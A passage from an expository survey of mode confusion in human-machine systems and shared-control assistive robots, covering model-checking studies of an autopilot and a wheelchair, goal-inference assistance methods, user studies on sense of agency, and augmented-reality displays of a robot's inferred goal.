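Leveson and Palmer had found the same flaw by reading a specification, and had proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. When Rushby made this change, the program found a surprise that they had not reported. Selecting altitude hold now disarmed the capture, contrary to the pilot's model. Rushby reversed that part of the repair, and the program found another surprise. A second press of the capture button during the level-off cancelled the capture in the pilot's model, but the aircraft kept levelling off. The program found no more surprises once Rushby made the autopilot ignore the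 button during the level-off.

The final model has only seven states, and Rushby does not claim that it accurately describes the real MD-88. Still, each round of checking took minutes, and the repairs show how easily a sensible fix can create a new automation surprise. Larger models may also be practical to check, since engineers routinely check hardware designs with tens of millions of states.

The same method can test a display. To represent a pilot who misremembers, Rushby added a rule that flips the pilot's yes or no at random, and the program found errors in many places. Rushby then added a light that shows whether the capture is armed and had the modelled pilot read it before every action. With this change, the pilot's actions no longer led to surprises. This result depends on the pilot looking at the light every time, which the cockpit studies give reason to doubt.

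For new designs, Rushby proposes starting with the mental model that the manual would teach and checking the machine against it. The engineer then simplifies that model the way operators do with experience. Denis Javaux, who studied how pilots' knowledge changes, describes two such simplifications: people forget rules they rarely need, and they merge similar rules into one. The engineer checks the machine against the simplified model too and changes the design until it passes. The aim is a machine whose behavior a simple mental model can predict, whether or not any operator holds exactly that model.

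Others have built variants of the method. Degani and Michael Heymann combine the two state machines into one and search it for states in which the two disagree. Another of their procedures generates the interface and the manual's contents from the machine's model. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) pair the search with a simulation of pilots and automation over time. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) checked the specification of a driver-operated system. They found that three ambiguities allowed more than one behaviour in 23 transitions, and that 52 transitions could leave the driver unsure of the system's state.

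### What counts as a confusion

Bredereke and Lankenau set out to define mode confusion rigorously after noticing that no earlier work had done so. Their motto is that "the user must not be surprised". Their definition uses four descriptions. REQ is how the machine and its surroundings actually behave, and REQᴹ is how the user thinks they behave. SENSE turns events in the world into what the user notices, and SENSEᴹ is the user's idea of what they can notice. The perceived machine is SENSE(REQ), and the expected machine is SENSEᴹ(REQᴹ).

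The comparison between them uses a relation called failures refinement. Each description consists of the sequences of events that can occur, called traces, and the events that the machine may refuse after each trace. A trace paired with a set of events that the machine may refuse is a failure. A process P refines a process S, written S ⊑ P, when

traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S).

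In words, P never does anything that S rules out, and never refuses anything that S guarantees. After dialling a number, for example, a caller expects either a ringing tone or an engaged tone. Either one is fine, but silence would be a surprise, and so would the caller's own phone starting to ring. An automation surprise exists when the perceived machine does not refine the expected one:

SENSEᴹ(REQᴹ) ⋢ SENSE(REQ)

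A mode confusion is an automation surprise that remains when the models of the robot's behavior and the user's expectations include only what matters for safety. Not every automation surprise is therefore a mode confusion. Because the definition compares two models, a mode confusion exists if any possible sequence of events would expose a mismatch between them, even if no user has encountered it yet.

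Bredereke and Lankenau require the relation to hold in only one direction, whereas Rushby, Leveson, and Degani and Heymann want the two models to match exactly. A user who knows that they don't know which of two things a machine will do will not be surprised by either. This is logically sound, but it oddly implies that someone who expects nothing in particular can never be confused. A person steering a robot arm who thinks "it may go for the cup or the tissues" does not count as confused, but still cannot predict the arm's next movement.

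In *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (2002), Bredereke and Lankenau treat such vagueness as an indirect danger. They describe an uncommanded mode change as an internal choice by the machine. The user has to keep every possible outcome in mind until an event reveals which one occurred, and if that takes long, there may be too many to track.

Confusion can have four causes. The user may misunderstand the machine or its surroundings. The user may know the machine well but leave out something important when simplifying that knowledge for the task. The user may miss an event because they cannot perceive it or are paying attention to something else. Or the user may have a correct model but apply it wrongly, for instance by forgetting the current mode.

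Five recommendations follow from these causes:

- Make the machine deterministic, so that the user has one future to track. Where the software makes a choice of its own, add a signal that reveals it.
- Check that the user can physically perceive every event that matters for safety.
- Check that the user will also consciously notice those events.
- Write down the machine's requirements explicitly and rigorously, so that the training material can be complete.
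- Document the safety-relevant part separately, or mark it clearly, so that users learn what to concentrate on.

### The Rolland study

Bredereke and Lankenau tested the wheelchair Rolland, a machine of practical size with 27 sonar sensors and a top speed of 84 centimetres per second. They examined how it avoids obstacles and then steers back, where confusion is likely because the chair starts and ends both manoeuvres without a command.

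For the user's half, they interviewed Lankenau, an experienced driver of the chair. He had seen the source code but, by their account, drove by an intuitive model that was structured differently. His model had four parts, called halt, user control, avoid and steer back. Nobody had written a requirements document, so they worked out the machine's half from the code. They did this after the interview so that a fresh look at the program would not influence the mental model.

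The full descriptions were far too large to check, so the researchers simplified both. They replaced speeds from −42 to 84 centimetres per second with "standstill", "slow" and "fast", and the map of obstacles with just the nearest one in the chair's path. The simplified descriptions together came to about 720 lines of CSP, a formal language for describing interacting processes. A program called FDR then compared them.

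The researchers found one confusion before running the program, when they had to write down what the driver can see. In a tight curve, the back of the chair swings outward and may be about to hit something behind the driver's head. The chair then changes course or stops for no reason the driver can see. FDR later produced another example, in which the driver steers forward and to the right at full speed and sees an obstacle at a safe distance, but the chair suddenly stops because of a closer one out of sight. The driver believes the chair is under user control, but it is in avoidance mode. Bredereke and Lankenau propose a feedback light that stays on whenever the chair is avoiding an obstacle or steering back.

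FDR also found two problems that were new to the researchers. One arises because the human senses work at different speeds. A driver feels the joystick at once but feels the chair accelerate only later, and so can give a second command before noticing the result of the first. This does little harm at wheelchair speeds, and the researchers dealt with it by assuming that the chair reacts slowly enough for the senses to keep up.

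The other was a plain error in Lankenau's mental model. He believed that the wheels straightened whenever the chair stopped, but the chair can turn its wheels while standing still. A driver who starts moving before steering makes a wider turn, and in a narrow space may not get past an obstacle that the chair could have cleared.

Bredereke's slides for *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* describe another problem, which involves how the chair steers back after avoiding an obstacle. It returns to its old heading unless the driver has moved the joystick in the meantime, and the simplified mental model did not handle the old joystick position correctly.

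After the corrections, FDR found no further confusions. One of its searches covered about 100,000 states and 300,000 transitions. Because the search was exhaustive, this is a mathematical proof. The researchers cleared the wheel error by refreshing Lankenau's knowledge, and the hidden-obstacle error by adding his blind spots to his model of his own senses. They handled the delay by adding an assumption about timing. In each case the check passed because they had changed the description of the driver or the driver's senses and left the chair's steering as it was. A new driver without the same corrections could still run into these confusions.

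### Whose expectations?

Bredereke and Lankenau acknowledge that their proof holds only for one person's mental model, and only as long as that model stays the same. People learn and forget, and they simplify what they know differently for each task. An expert user cannot reveal the mistakes that novices make, and users of assistive robots are often novices at first. The researchers had watched visitors and students drive the chair, but their aim was to improve its skills rather than to collect the drivers' mental models.

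Rushby answers that generic models are good enough for finding bad designs. This is persuasive for a machine like the MD-88's autopilot, where one hidden change of state makes any simple model wrong. It is much less secure as a claim about most surprises, because Rushby does not count them. Most of the surprises whose origin Trippe and Mauro could trace involved pilots' mistakes in operating the automation. Poor design may have led to some of those mistakes, but one cannot tell from the reports how many. Neither Rushby nor Bredereke and Lankenau tested whether people are surprised less often when they use a machine that has been checked and repaired.

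*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) lists accurately extracting a user's actual mental model as an open challenge. It mentions a proposal to build the model from questionnaires and refine it step by step until it is the smallest safe model.

A newer approach has a computer learn the model of the human. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) applies it to human-centred cyber-physical systems, machines that people and software control together. The human is a simulated driver who follows another car along a single lane, built in ACT-R, a psychological model of perception, memory and decision. A learning program feeds the simulated driver sequences of following distances and records each response. It treats two sequences as leading to the same state if the driver responds the same way to everything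 that comes after them. It then tests its model on random sequences and revises it when a prediction is wrong. With four levels of distance, the program produced a state machine with 13 states and 52 transitions.

A second program treats driving as a game between the automation and this learned driver model. It searches for a strategy that keeps the car behind the one in front, whatever the driver model does. The resulting controller does nothing when there is no hazard, gives the driver a hint when the risk is low, and brakes when the risk is high.

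This removes the dependence on a single interview, but the learned model only approximates a simulated driver, which is itself a stand-in for a person. Hajnorouzi and colleagues have not yet run the loop that would feed the controller's failures back into the model. Their goal is also to avoid collisions, and their model covers how the driver responds to traffic, not what the driver expects the car to do. In one step of a sample run, the driver chooses to accelerate and the controller brakes instead. This is safe, but it is an uncommanded mode change of the kind that surprised pilots, and the analysis does not cover whether the driver would understand it.

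### A guess in place of a mode

Rolland's inference of the driver's goal was easy to write as a state machine because it has almost no memory. It depends on the joystick's current direction, which the driver can feel, and the doorpost's position, which the driver can usually see. None of the confusions that Bredereke and Lankenau report came from the chair choosing the wrong side. Steering back, which does depend on the past, was one of the places where the mental model failed.

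The behaviour of a robot arm that keeps a belief about the user's goal always depends on earlier input. In the example of the mug and the tissues, each push multiplied the odds by 1.5. If the robot heads for the likelier object, its half of the model is a counter of pushes left minus pushes right. At 30 readings a second, ten seconds of steering give at most 601 values, which is very few for a model checker. Suppose the user's half is the rule "it helps toward wherever I pushed last". The sequence left, left, right violates this rule. On the third push the user expects help toward the tissues, but the robot still favours the mug and the arm moves at a fifth of its normal speed.

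The main obstacle, at least in this simple case, is therefore the mental model the user needs rather than size. The only model that always fits is the counter itself, and nobody can keep count of joystick readings while reaching for a cup. Rushby suggests that a system may be too complex for reliable use if the simplest mental model that can track it needs many states, and this controller fails that test.

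In real controllers the weight of a push also changes with the arm's position, so the belief can take any value between 0 and 1. An engineer could round it to "mug", "tissues" or "undecided", much as Bredereke and Lankenau rounded the wheelchair's speeds. But then the same push in the same rounded state sometimes changes the robot's goal and sometimes does not, and the user cannot tell which has happened. Bredereke and Lankenau call this an internal choice, and their remedy is a signal that shows the user which choice was made. For a robot that infers goals, this signal would be a display of the inferred goal or an equivalent cue. The user could then read the current goal instead of keeping count, as Rushby's forgetful pilot reads the light.

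Controllers that infer the goal with a large language model, as CASPER does, are harder to check because they have no short set of written rules to turn into a state machine. An engineer could try to learn an approximate state machine from the controller's behaviour, as Hajnorouzi and colleagues did for their simulated driver. Searching it might still reveal confusions, but finding none would not prove that the real controller is free of them. A signal showing the current goal would still work, since it does not depend on knowing how the controller chose that goal, but it would not warn the user that the goal is about to change.

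## Guessing better and helping quietly

A goal signal gives the user one more thing to watch, and the cockpit studies found that people often do not watch such signals when it matters. Many engineers who build shared control would rather leave it out and make a robot that guesses well and helps gently enough that the user can correct a wrong guess with a moment's steering. The user can see the arm, and if it drifts toward the wrong object, a push the other way corrects both the arm's path and the robot's estimate of the goal. Drivers use power steering in much the same way, without being told what it is doing.

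Inferring the goal from ordinary steering also spares the user from having to state it. Song, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robot Trajectron V2* that wheelchair users often choose their path as the surroundings change, and that some people, such as those who control a device through a brain implant, may find it hard or impossible to specify a goal.

### Help in proportion to confidence

*A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) gave this approach its standard form. Policy blending is a weighted sum of the user's and the robot's commands, in which the robot's weight, α, can change from moment to moment. Many older assistants are special cases. A robot that takes over near the object has an α that jumps to 1 at some distance, and a robot that only nudges has an α with a low ceiling. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that α should depend, among other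 things, on how confident the robot is in its guess. An unsure robot then leaves the arm to the user, so the guesses it is least sure of should do the least damage.

In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012), eight students controlled HERB, a robot whose arm followed the movements of their own, to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. The robot had the correct target in half of the tasks and assumed the nearer object was the target in the rest. *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) reports that the robot kept to the wrong guess until the user's arm came closer to the correct object. The robot's confidence was max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the guessed object and D is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. A timid version raised α, the robot's share of control, with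 confidence up to a ceiling. An aggressive version took over completely once confidence passed a threshold.

A task took about 28 seconds on average. Wrong guesses added about 30 seconds, and objects that were hard to reach added about 23. When the robot guessed right and the object was hard to reach, every participant was faster with the aggressive help and preferred it. When the robot guessed wrong, they clearly preferred the timid help. Opinions split when the guess was right and the task was easy. Some people chose the timid help, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. The aggressive help was 19 seconds slower overall, but this figure depends heavily on how often the researchers made the robot guess wrong.

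These results mostly favour the engineers' view, since the trouble came from wrong guesses and better predictors make fewer of them. But participants also said that once they had seen the robot make a mistake, they did not trust the aggressive help and could not tell from its movement whether it was right. Better prediction would not make the remaining mistakes easier to spot. The confidence measure is also a weak point because it is based on nearness. If the robot is heading for the wrong object, its confidence in that wrong guess rises as the hand gets closer.

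### Helping toward every likely goal

On a crowded table, a robot may stay unsure for most of the reach, and a robot that waits for confidence gives little help in the meantime. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, observe that it can often help without knowing the goal. If the mug and the tissues both stand at the far side of the table, the hand has to cross the table either way. Their controller therefore never settles on one goal. It chooses the action a that maximises

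Σ b(g) · Q_g(s, a)

where s is the current state of the arm, b(g) is the robot's belief in goal g, and Q_g(s, a) is how good the action would be if g were certainly the goal, counting what follows from it. (Javdani and colleagues work with costs and minimise them, which comes to the same thing.)

Suppose the mug is 40 centimetres ahead and 10 to the left, the tissues are 40 ahead and 10 to the right, and the robot estimates that the user is equally likely to want either. Moving the hand one centimetre straight ahead brings it 0.97 centimetres closer to each. Moving it one centimetre toward the mug brings it 1 centimetre closer to the mug but only 0.88 closer to the tissues, an average of 0.94, so moving straight ahead is better. If the estimated probability that the user wants the mug rises to 0.88, the best direction is about 11 degrees left of straight ahead, while the mug is at 14 degrees.

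The sum is an approximation. An ideal planner would also account for what the robot will learn from the user's later pushes, but computing that is intractable. Javdani and colleagues instead use hindsight optimization, in which the robot plans as if it will learn the true goal right after the current step. The robot therefore never moves just to test what the user wants, which they count as an advantage because such probing would frustrate people. It also never moves just to show the user its estimate of the goal. That would be pointless in their model, which assumes the user steers as though there were no help.

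The controller also pays a penalty for departing from the user's command, equal to the square of the difference. If the value of a position falls evenly with distance from the goal, which is roughly true in their controller until the hand gets close, the best action has a simple form:

a = u + k · Σ b(g) · n_g

Here u is the user's command, n_g is an arrow of length 1 from the hand toward goal g, and k is the strength of the help. Ordinary blending shrinks the user's share as the robot's share grows, but this formula keeps the user's command at full weight and adds the robot's pull to it. The pull never exceeds k, so if k is smaller than a full push, the user can always overpower it. This is probably the best form of the claim that the user can always steer against the help. When the hand is midway between the two objects and the robot assigns both the same probability, the arrows cancel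 and the robot adds no pull.

A drawback of the same formula is that the arm starts moving toward the objects by itself when the user lets go of the joystick, because u is then zero but the pull remains.

Javdani and colleagues compared this controller with predict-then-blend help, which picks the most likely goal and gives more help as the robot's hand gets closer to it. Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with each system, without being told how either one worked. With hindsight optimization they were significantly faster (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks significantly less (p = 0.021). They noticed the gain in speed but did not like the system more. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization), with 4 as neutral, the average was 2.9. With only ten people, this lean toward blending was not statistically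 significant.

Their comments explain some of it. One participant could do things a little faster but disliked feeling that the robot had a mind of its own. Another complained that it "did things that I was not expecting", which is an automation surprise. A third disliked it at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. Since nobody had explained the system, the study doesn't show whether people disliked the help itself or disliked not understanding it. Javdani and colleagues suggest that an explanation or more practice might have changed people's minds. A longer version of the work in 2018 extended the method from teleoperation to human-robot teams.

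### Assistants that learn

Both experiments are more than ten years old, and their robots guessed the user's goal with simple rules based on distance. Newer assistants learn from recorded behaviour and avoid some of the older robots' mistakes.

One such mistake comes from averaging the user's command with the robot's. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, the user steers right to avoid it, and the robot plans to pass on the left. Both commands are safe, but an equal blend of them goes straight into the obstacle. Song and colleagues call this the disagreement dilemma. Their navigation assistant, RT-V2, learns from demonstrations what people tend to do next in a given situation, and its prediction can have several peaks, such as "pass left" and "pass right". It multiplies the probability of each intention by the probability that someone with that intention would give the user's latest command.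 When the user steers right, "pass right" becomes the most probable intention, so the robot passes on the right. Song and colleagues tested RT-V2 with people using a keyboard and with monkeys steering through brain implants, and found that it estimated intentions better than existing methods.

They also describe a problem that better learning can reduce but probably not remove. When the user's command suddenly disagrees with the prediction, it may be noise from the joystick or the implant, or the user may have changed their mind, and a single command isn't enough to distinguish the two. If the assistant filters the command out, it may carry the user to the wrong goal, and if it obeys, it offers no protection from noise.

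Diffusion-based assistants, which appeared in 2023, can work without a list of goals. Their designers train a neural network on examples of competent movement until it can turn random noise, step by step, into a sensible action. To help a user, the system adds some noise to the user's command and has the network clean up the result. The amount of noise plays the role of α, and adding more moves the action away from the user's command and towards the training examples. Other recent assistants, such as the error-prone CASPER, use cameras and large models to recognise goals that no designer listed.

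These methods should make wrong guesses rarer and help more natural. But an assistant that corrects the user's commands may have no explicit belief b(g) about the user's goal. The user then has even less chance of working out what it is heading for, and the designer has no ready-made belief to display.

### What the best strategy requires the user to know

Javdani and colleagues concede that their model doesn't account for how users adapt to the help, and their recordings show how much that matters. One participant who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the work, corrected it only when necessary, and never pushed forward because the robot always did. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. Javdani and colleagues hoped to extend the model to a two-player game.

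*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed a game of this kind, with the broader aim of getting machines to learn what people want. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on, which for an assistive arm would be the goal. Both know the initial probability of each goal, and both see the state of the world and, after every round, what the other did.

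Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is a best pair of strategies for the robot and the person that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, except that the person's strategy also depends on the goal. To prove this, they imagine a coordinator who sees everything both players see but doesn't know the goal. Before each round, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and tells the person which way to push for each possible goal, such as the mug or the tissues. The coordinator can base these instructions only on the current state and the probability of each goal given the moves so far. The robot has seen the same moves, so these probabilities are its belief.

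The person's list therefore changes with the robot's belief. When the robot already gives the mug a high probability, someone who wants the mug can relax, while someone who wants the tissues may need to push hard and early. To use the right list, the person has to know what the robot believes. In the game, the person can calculate this because they know the starting probabilities, have seen every move and know how the robot interprets them. The user of a real arm can hardly do that calculation while steering, and Liu and colleagues' participants did little better than guess.

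One of the paper's examples shows why it helps a person to know the robot's belief. A person makes two items, which can be staples or paperclips, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone acting alone would make two staples. But a robot that sees two staples infers that the person wants staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person does better by giving up 0.02 and making one of each, but needs to know how the robot will interpret the choice to see that.

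In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a demonstrator who chose movements that would teach the robot with one who simply took the best route. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the teacher did better on every measure. It also helped if the robot expected its teacher to be fairly competent but not perfect, which corresponds to an intermediate value of β. Real users can do some of this teaching. Dragan and colleagues found that people can make their input express their intention more clearly, although differences between a human arm and the robot's make this harder.

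The theorem describes the best that two perfectly coordinated players could do, so it doesn't prove that every assistive robot needs a display. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it clearly infeasible to program a person to follow such a policy. If two objects are far apart, a user who ignores the robot's belief and steers straight for one of them may lose almost nothing. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) makes the theory more realistic by dropping the requirement that the person be rational, but its method still relies on the person having full information. The dispute is about how much a user of a real arm loses by not knowing the robot's belief, which nobody seems to have measured. The loss should be largest where the candidate goals are close together, because the user's own steering then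 gives the least information about what the robot has concluded.

A robot can also model how the user adapts to it. The robot in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* estimates whether the user will adapt, and tries to guide them toward an effective strategy, sometimes against their preference, without losing their trust. This removes the assumption that people ignore the help, but it could make the robot harder to understand, since the user may feel the arm pulling the wrong way both when it is deliberately guiding them and when it has guessed the wrong goal.

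### The feeling of control

Farhadi and colleagues argue that how well the robot infers the user's goal determines whether its help strengthens or weakens the user's sense of agency, the experience of controlling what happens through one's own actions. When the inference is accurate, they argue, the help feels like an extension of the user's will. If so, a robot that guesses well enough would not need to explain its actions.

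An experiment in which the robot could not guess wrong casts doubt on this. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people used a joystick to reach for objects with a robot arm. There was a single goal, and the robot was given it. The robot's command pointed straight at the goal, and α set how much that command influenced the direction of movement. The user still controlled the speed, and the arm moved only while the user pushed the joystick, except right at the goal.

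Each participant grasped a small can in five pairs of trials, without knowing the level of help, and then rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". The ratings fell as α rose from 0 to 1, mostly in the middle of the range. Participants could usually tell two levels apart if α differed by 0.2 or more, but at a difference of 0.1 most thought the two were equal. So a small amount of help may reduce the user's sense of control only slightly, and may even go unnoticed.

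More help also made the arm's path shorter. Across all 120 rated trials, longer paths were associated with a stronger sense of agency (correlation 0.52). Collier and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between performance and agency. The correlation pools all five levels of help, though, so it may mostly reflect that raising α both shortens the path and weakens the feeling of control. Some trials with a high α had a nearly ideal path and still got an agency rating above neutral.

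Collier and colleagues explain the loss with the comparator model from cognitive science, in which people compare the result they expected from an action with the result they get. They propose measuring the mismatch as the angle between the user's command and the robot's movement. Larger angles went with lower agency ratings, and a controller could calculate the angle continuously and reduce its help when the angle grows. The model also explains the result for the robot that was always right, because someone who pushes left and sees the arm go forward experiences a mismatch even if forward is the better way to their goal.

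In the second half of the study, participants chose α themselves with a dial. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54 percent of the 192 trials, near 1 in 20 percent, and 0 (no help) in only 5 percent. In two-thirds of the trials the setting did not change during the reach, although participants could also adjust the dial before they started. The dial always began at 0.5, which the researchers acknowledge may have drawn people toward the middle. Most participants were young, and the researchers warn that the results may not carry over to people with disabilities, who may experience agency differently.

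In an older study that Collier and colleagues cite, people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm over three weeks, either manually or with full autonomy. Autonomy took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute this to the tasks being fairly easy, which fits their own finding that people welcome strong help mainly when a task is hard. Javdani and colleagues note that the two methods took about equally long, so users gained no speed by giving up control. But participants in their own study did gain speed and still leaned toward the slower system. In another experiment that Collier and colleagues mention, people who could customise how the robot shared control chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying it.

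Collier and colleagues also cite several experiments in which more automation improved the sense of agency. In one, people credited themselves with the improvement even when they knew about the help. The loss of agency seems to depend on how the help interferes with what the user is doing, so designers may be able to reduce it by changing how the robot helps.

### Stepping in only when needed

If mismatches are what people mind, the robot could leave the user's command alone unless it is likely to go badly, an approach called minimal intervention. A typical controller finds the value of the best available action and sets a tolerance below it. Of all the actions within the tolerance, it picks the one closest to the user's command. A command that is good enough goes through unchanged, and a bad one gets the smallest correction that brings it within the tolerance. The robot always takes its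 own best action if the tolerance is zero and never interferes if it is very large. Song and colleagues mention several learned assistants that similarly accept a less than ideal movement to stay close to the user's input.

Another version hands control back to the user when the two commands disagree by more than some threshold. Song and colleagues object that a noisy joystick or a slip can also cause a large disagreement, so its size does not show that the user intended it. They also find no theoretical basis for choosing the threshold.

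Minimal intervention fits Collier and colleagues' findings because it keeps the angle between command and movement small most of the time. It also works well for actions that are mistakes whatever the user wants, such as hitting the table. It is less helpful when someone is reaching for one of several objects, because whether a push toward the tissues needs correcting depends on whether the user wants the tissues. The robot must then rely on its guess again, and if it wrongly guesses that the user wants the mug, it will "correct" a push that was already right.

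A robot that intervenes less often should surprise its user less often, but each intervention may be harder to understand. A user whose commands nearly always go through unchanged has good reason to expect the next one to do the same, and gets little practice with the exceptions. The Rolland wheelchair, for example, leaves the steering to the driver until an obstacle comes close, and even an experienced driver's mental model was missing some of the cases in which it intervenes.

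## Showing the user the goal the robot has inferred

When an assistive robot does not display the goal it has inferred, the user has to spot a wrong guess from the arm's movement alone. Engineers who favour displaying the goal think this asks too much of the user, because people cannot correct a guess they cannot see.

If a marker shows which object the robot has inferred as the goal, the user can see at a glance whether to let the robot continue or resist it. Liu and colleagues point out that the arm's movement alone may fit several objects. The marker doesn't affect how the arm moves, so the designer can add it without weakening or reshaping the robot's help.

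Markers also help when the object detector misses an object, a failure the user can't fix by steering. If the detector has missed the tissues, the robot will treat every push toward them as a push toward something else. A user who sees markers on the mug and the plate but none on the tissues can at least tell why the arm keeps pulling away.

### Headsets on wheelchairs

In *Head-Mounted Augmented Reality for Explainable Robotic Wheelchair Assistance*, Zolotas, Elsdon and Demiris (2018) connected a Microsoft HoloLens to a wheelchair that shares control with its driver. The HoloLens is an augmented-reality headset, a pair of see-through glasses that draws graphics over the wearer's view of the room. They wanted to help drivers who struggle to form a mental model of why the chair goes a different way from the one they steer.

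This chair corrects the driver only to prevent a collision. Its controller predicts where the current joystick command would take the chair, and if the path is clear, it sends the command to the motors unchanged. Otherwise it compares a range of speeds and turns and picks the best compromise between avoiding obstacles and doing what the driver asked.

The headset showed a grey path on the floor marking where the current command would take the chair over the next two seconds. Green circles marked the places where the path met an obstacle, so the driver could see a correction coming. Straight ahead, a green arrow showed the joystick command and a red arrow showed the command that the controller actually sent. A rear-view display above the driver's normal line of sight showed the picture from a camera on the back of the seat.

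Sixteen able-bodied people aged 20 to 31 drove a course four times, through a narrow passage and a doorway and around obstacles. Everyone wore the headset, but only one group saw the graphics, and that group drove the fourth run without them. The group that never saw graphics was faster on every run. The group that saw them improved more from its first run but took longer to level off.

On a scale of 1 to 5, drivers rated the rear-view display 4.1, the arrows 3.1, and the path and the obstacle markers 2.4 each. They preferred seeing the room behind the chair to seeing graphics that explained the controller. The rear-view display also let drivers turn their heads less while reversing, which could matter a great deal to someone with a spinal cord injury.

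Some of the trouble came from the HoloLens, which could draw only in a window about 30 degrees wide and 17.5 degrees high. Some drivers said they rarely noticed the graphics on the floor. Others misunderstood the arrows and asked whether they were supposed to steer so that the green one matched the red one, so a display that needs explaining can itself give users a new wrong idea about the robot.

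In a second study, *Towards explainable shared control using augmented reality*, Zolotas and Demiris (2020) added eye tracking to the headset and examined how drivers recovered when something went wrong because the chair had not behaved as expected. They found that the graphics shortened the recovery. Recovery time seems a fairer test than total driving time, because a driver who understands the chair need not be faster on a clear stretch but should lose less time when the chair does something surprising. In the doctoral thesis *Explainable shared control in assistive robotics*, which covers both studies, Zolotas makes the same case for showing and helping as parts of one design.

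Brooks and Szafir (2020) point out in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control* that the chairs in these experiments did not guess a destination. The graphics therefore explained corrections, which usually have a cause that the driver can see, such as a wall. A robot arm's guess about the user's goal has no visible cause, so a display should have more to add there.

### Where the eyes go

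The slower times on the wheelchair course fit an objection that many engineers raise against displays. Liu and colleagues complain that displays need extra hardware and, more seriously, split the user's attention between controlling the robot and monitoring the feedback. Head movements on the course also suggest that the graphics divided drivers' attention. Drivers with graphics faced the rear-view display and the arrows about half of the time, and the obstacle markers about a third of the time. Drivers without graphics spent more than three-quarters of the time facing the spots where those markers would have been. Head direction is only a rough guide to where someone is looking, but the graphics seem to have drawn drivers' attention up and away from the floor ahead.

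The usual reply is that augmented reality puts the information where the user is already looking, unlike a screen off to one side. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim with 30 people and a robot dog in a cluttered room. The robot scouted for work stations, and the participants followed it from one to the next and did a word puzzle at each. Half wore augmented-reality glasses and half carried a phone. Both groups got the same information, including the robot's position, its planned path and their own route.

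The researchers stopped the task three times. Each time, they blanked the participants' view and asked three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings. At the first stop, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. Across the three stops, though, people with glasses were no better at working out what the robot would do next, or at noticing an overhead obstacle, a person walking through, or a remote-controlled car that shot out from behind a table just before the first stop.

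Eye tracking explained this result. People with glasses looked at their map far less than the others looked at their phones, but they looked instead at the graphics floating in the room rather than at the room itself. They also felt less distracted than the phone users, which may be more worrying because they were no better at noticing what was going on around them.

Both groups had a display, and the participants were not steering the robot themselves, so the experiment does not show that displays do harm. It does suggest that how much a display distracts the user depends on what else they need to see. Someone reaching for a mug with a robot arm is already looking at the mug, so a marker on it takes little extra attention. A wheelchair driver has to watch for kerbs, children and door frames, and every graphic competes with those for attention.

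### Signals that wait and signals that interrupt

A picture of the inferred goal helps only while the user is looking at it. Mullen and colleagues call such a signal passive, and call a signal active if it reaches the user even when they are looking elsewhere. Their example is a person who is guiding a coffee cup onto a shelf and would like to turn to something else. They built both kinds of signal for a shared-control robot arm.

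The passive signal comes from a HoloLens. The wearer sees a path from the robot's gripper to each candidate goal, made of spheres that mark positions and arrows that show how the gripper will be turned. As the robot's belief in a goal, b(g), approaches 0, the path to g fades until it is fully transparent. As b(g) approaches 1, the path's colour shifts from a dull grey to a vivid orange. At the start of a task, the user sees several equally faint paths. As the robot learns from the user's steering, one path brightens and the others disappear.

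The active signal comes from a wristband. A small motor tightens a cord to squeeze the wrist, and six vibration motors sit around the band. The robot squeezes the wrist to get the user's attention, then buzzes in a pattern that suggests a direction. Alternating buzzes at the top and bottom of the wrist prompt the user to indicate whether the robot should go up or down.

A band that buzzed all the time would soon annoy its wearer, so the researchers needed a rule for choosing the moment. They compare the movement the robot is about to make with the best movement for each goal:

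C(s) = Σ b(g) · [Q_g(s, a_g) − Q_g(s, a_r)]

Here a_g is the best action if g is the goal, and a_r is the action the robot has chosen. In the study, Q_g is minus the squared distance remaining to g after the action. The bracketed term is the loss to a user who wants g if the robot takes a_r instead of a_g. C(s) is the average of these losses, weighted by the robot's belief in each goal. When C(s) exceeds a threshold, the wristband goes off.

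Suppose the robot is at (0, 0), moves in steps of length 1, and assigns equal probability to two shelves, at (10, 1) and (10, −1). Its controller helps toward every likely goal, so it moves straight ahead to (1, 0), which leaves a squared distance of 9² + 1² = 82 to either shelf. A step directly toward one shelf would leave a squared distance to that shelf of 9.05², or about 81.9. The difference, and so C, is about 0.10. The robot's uncertainty hardly matters yet, because the two routes are nearly the same.

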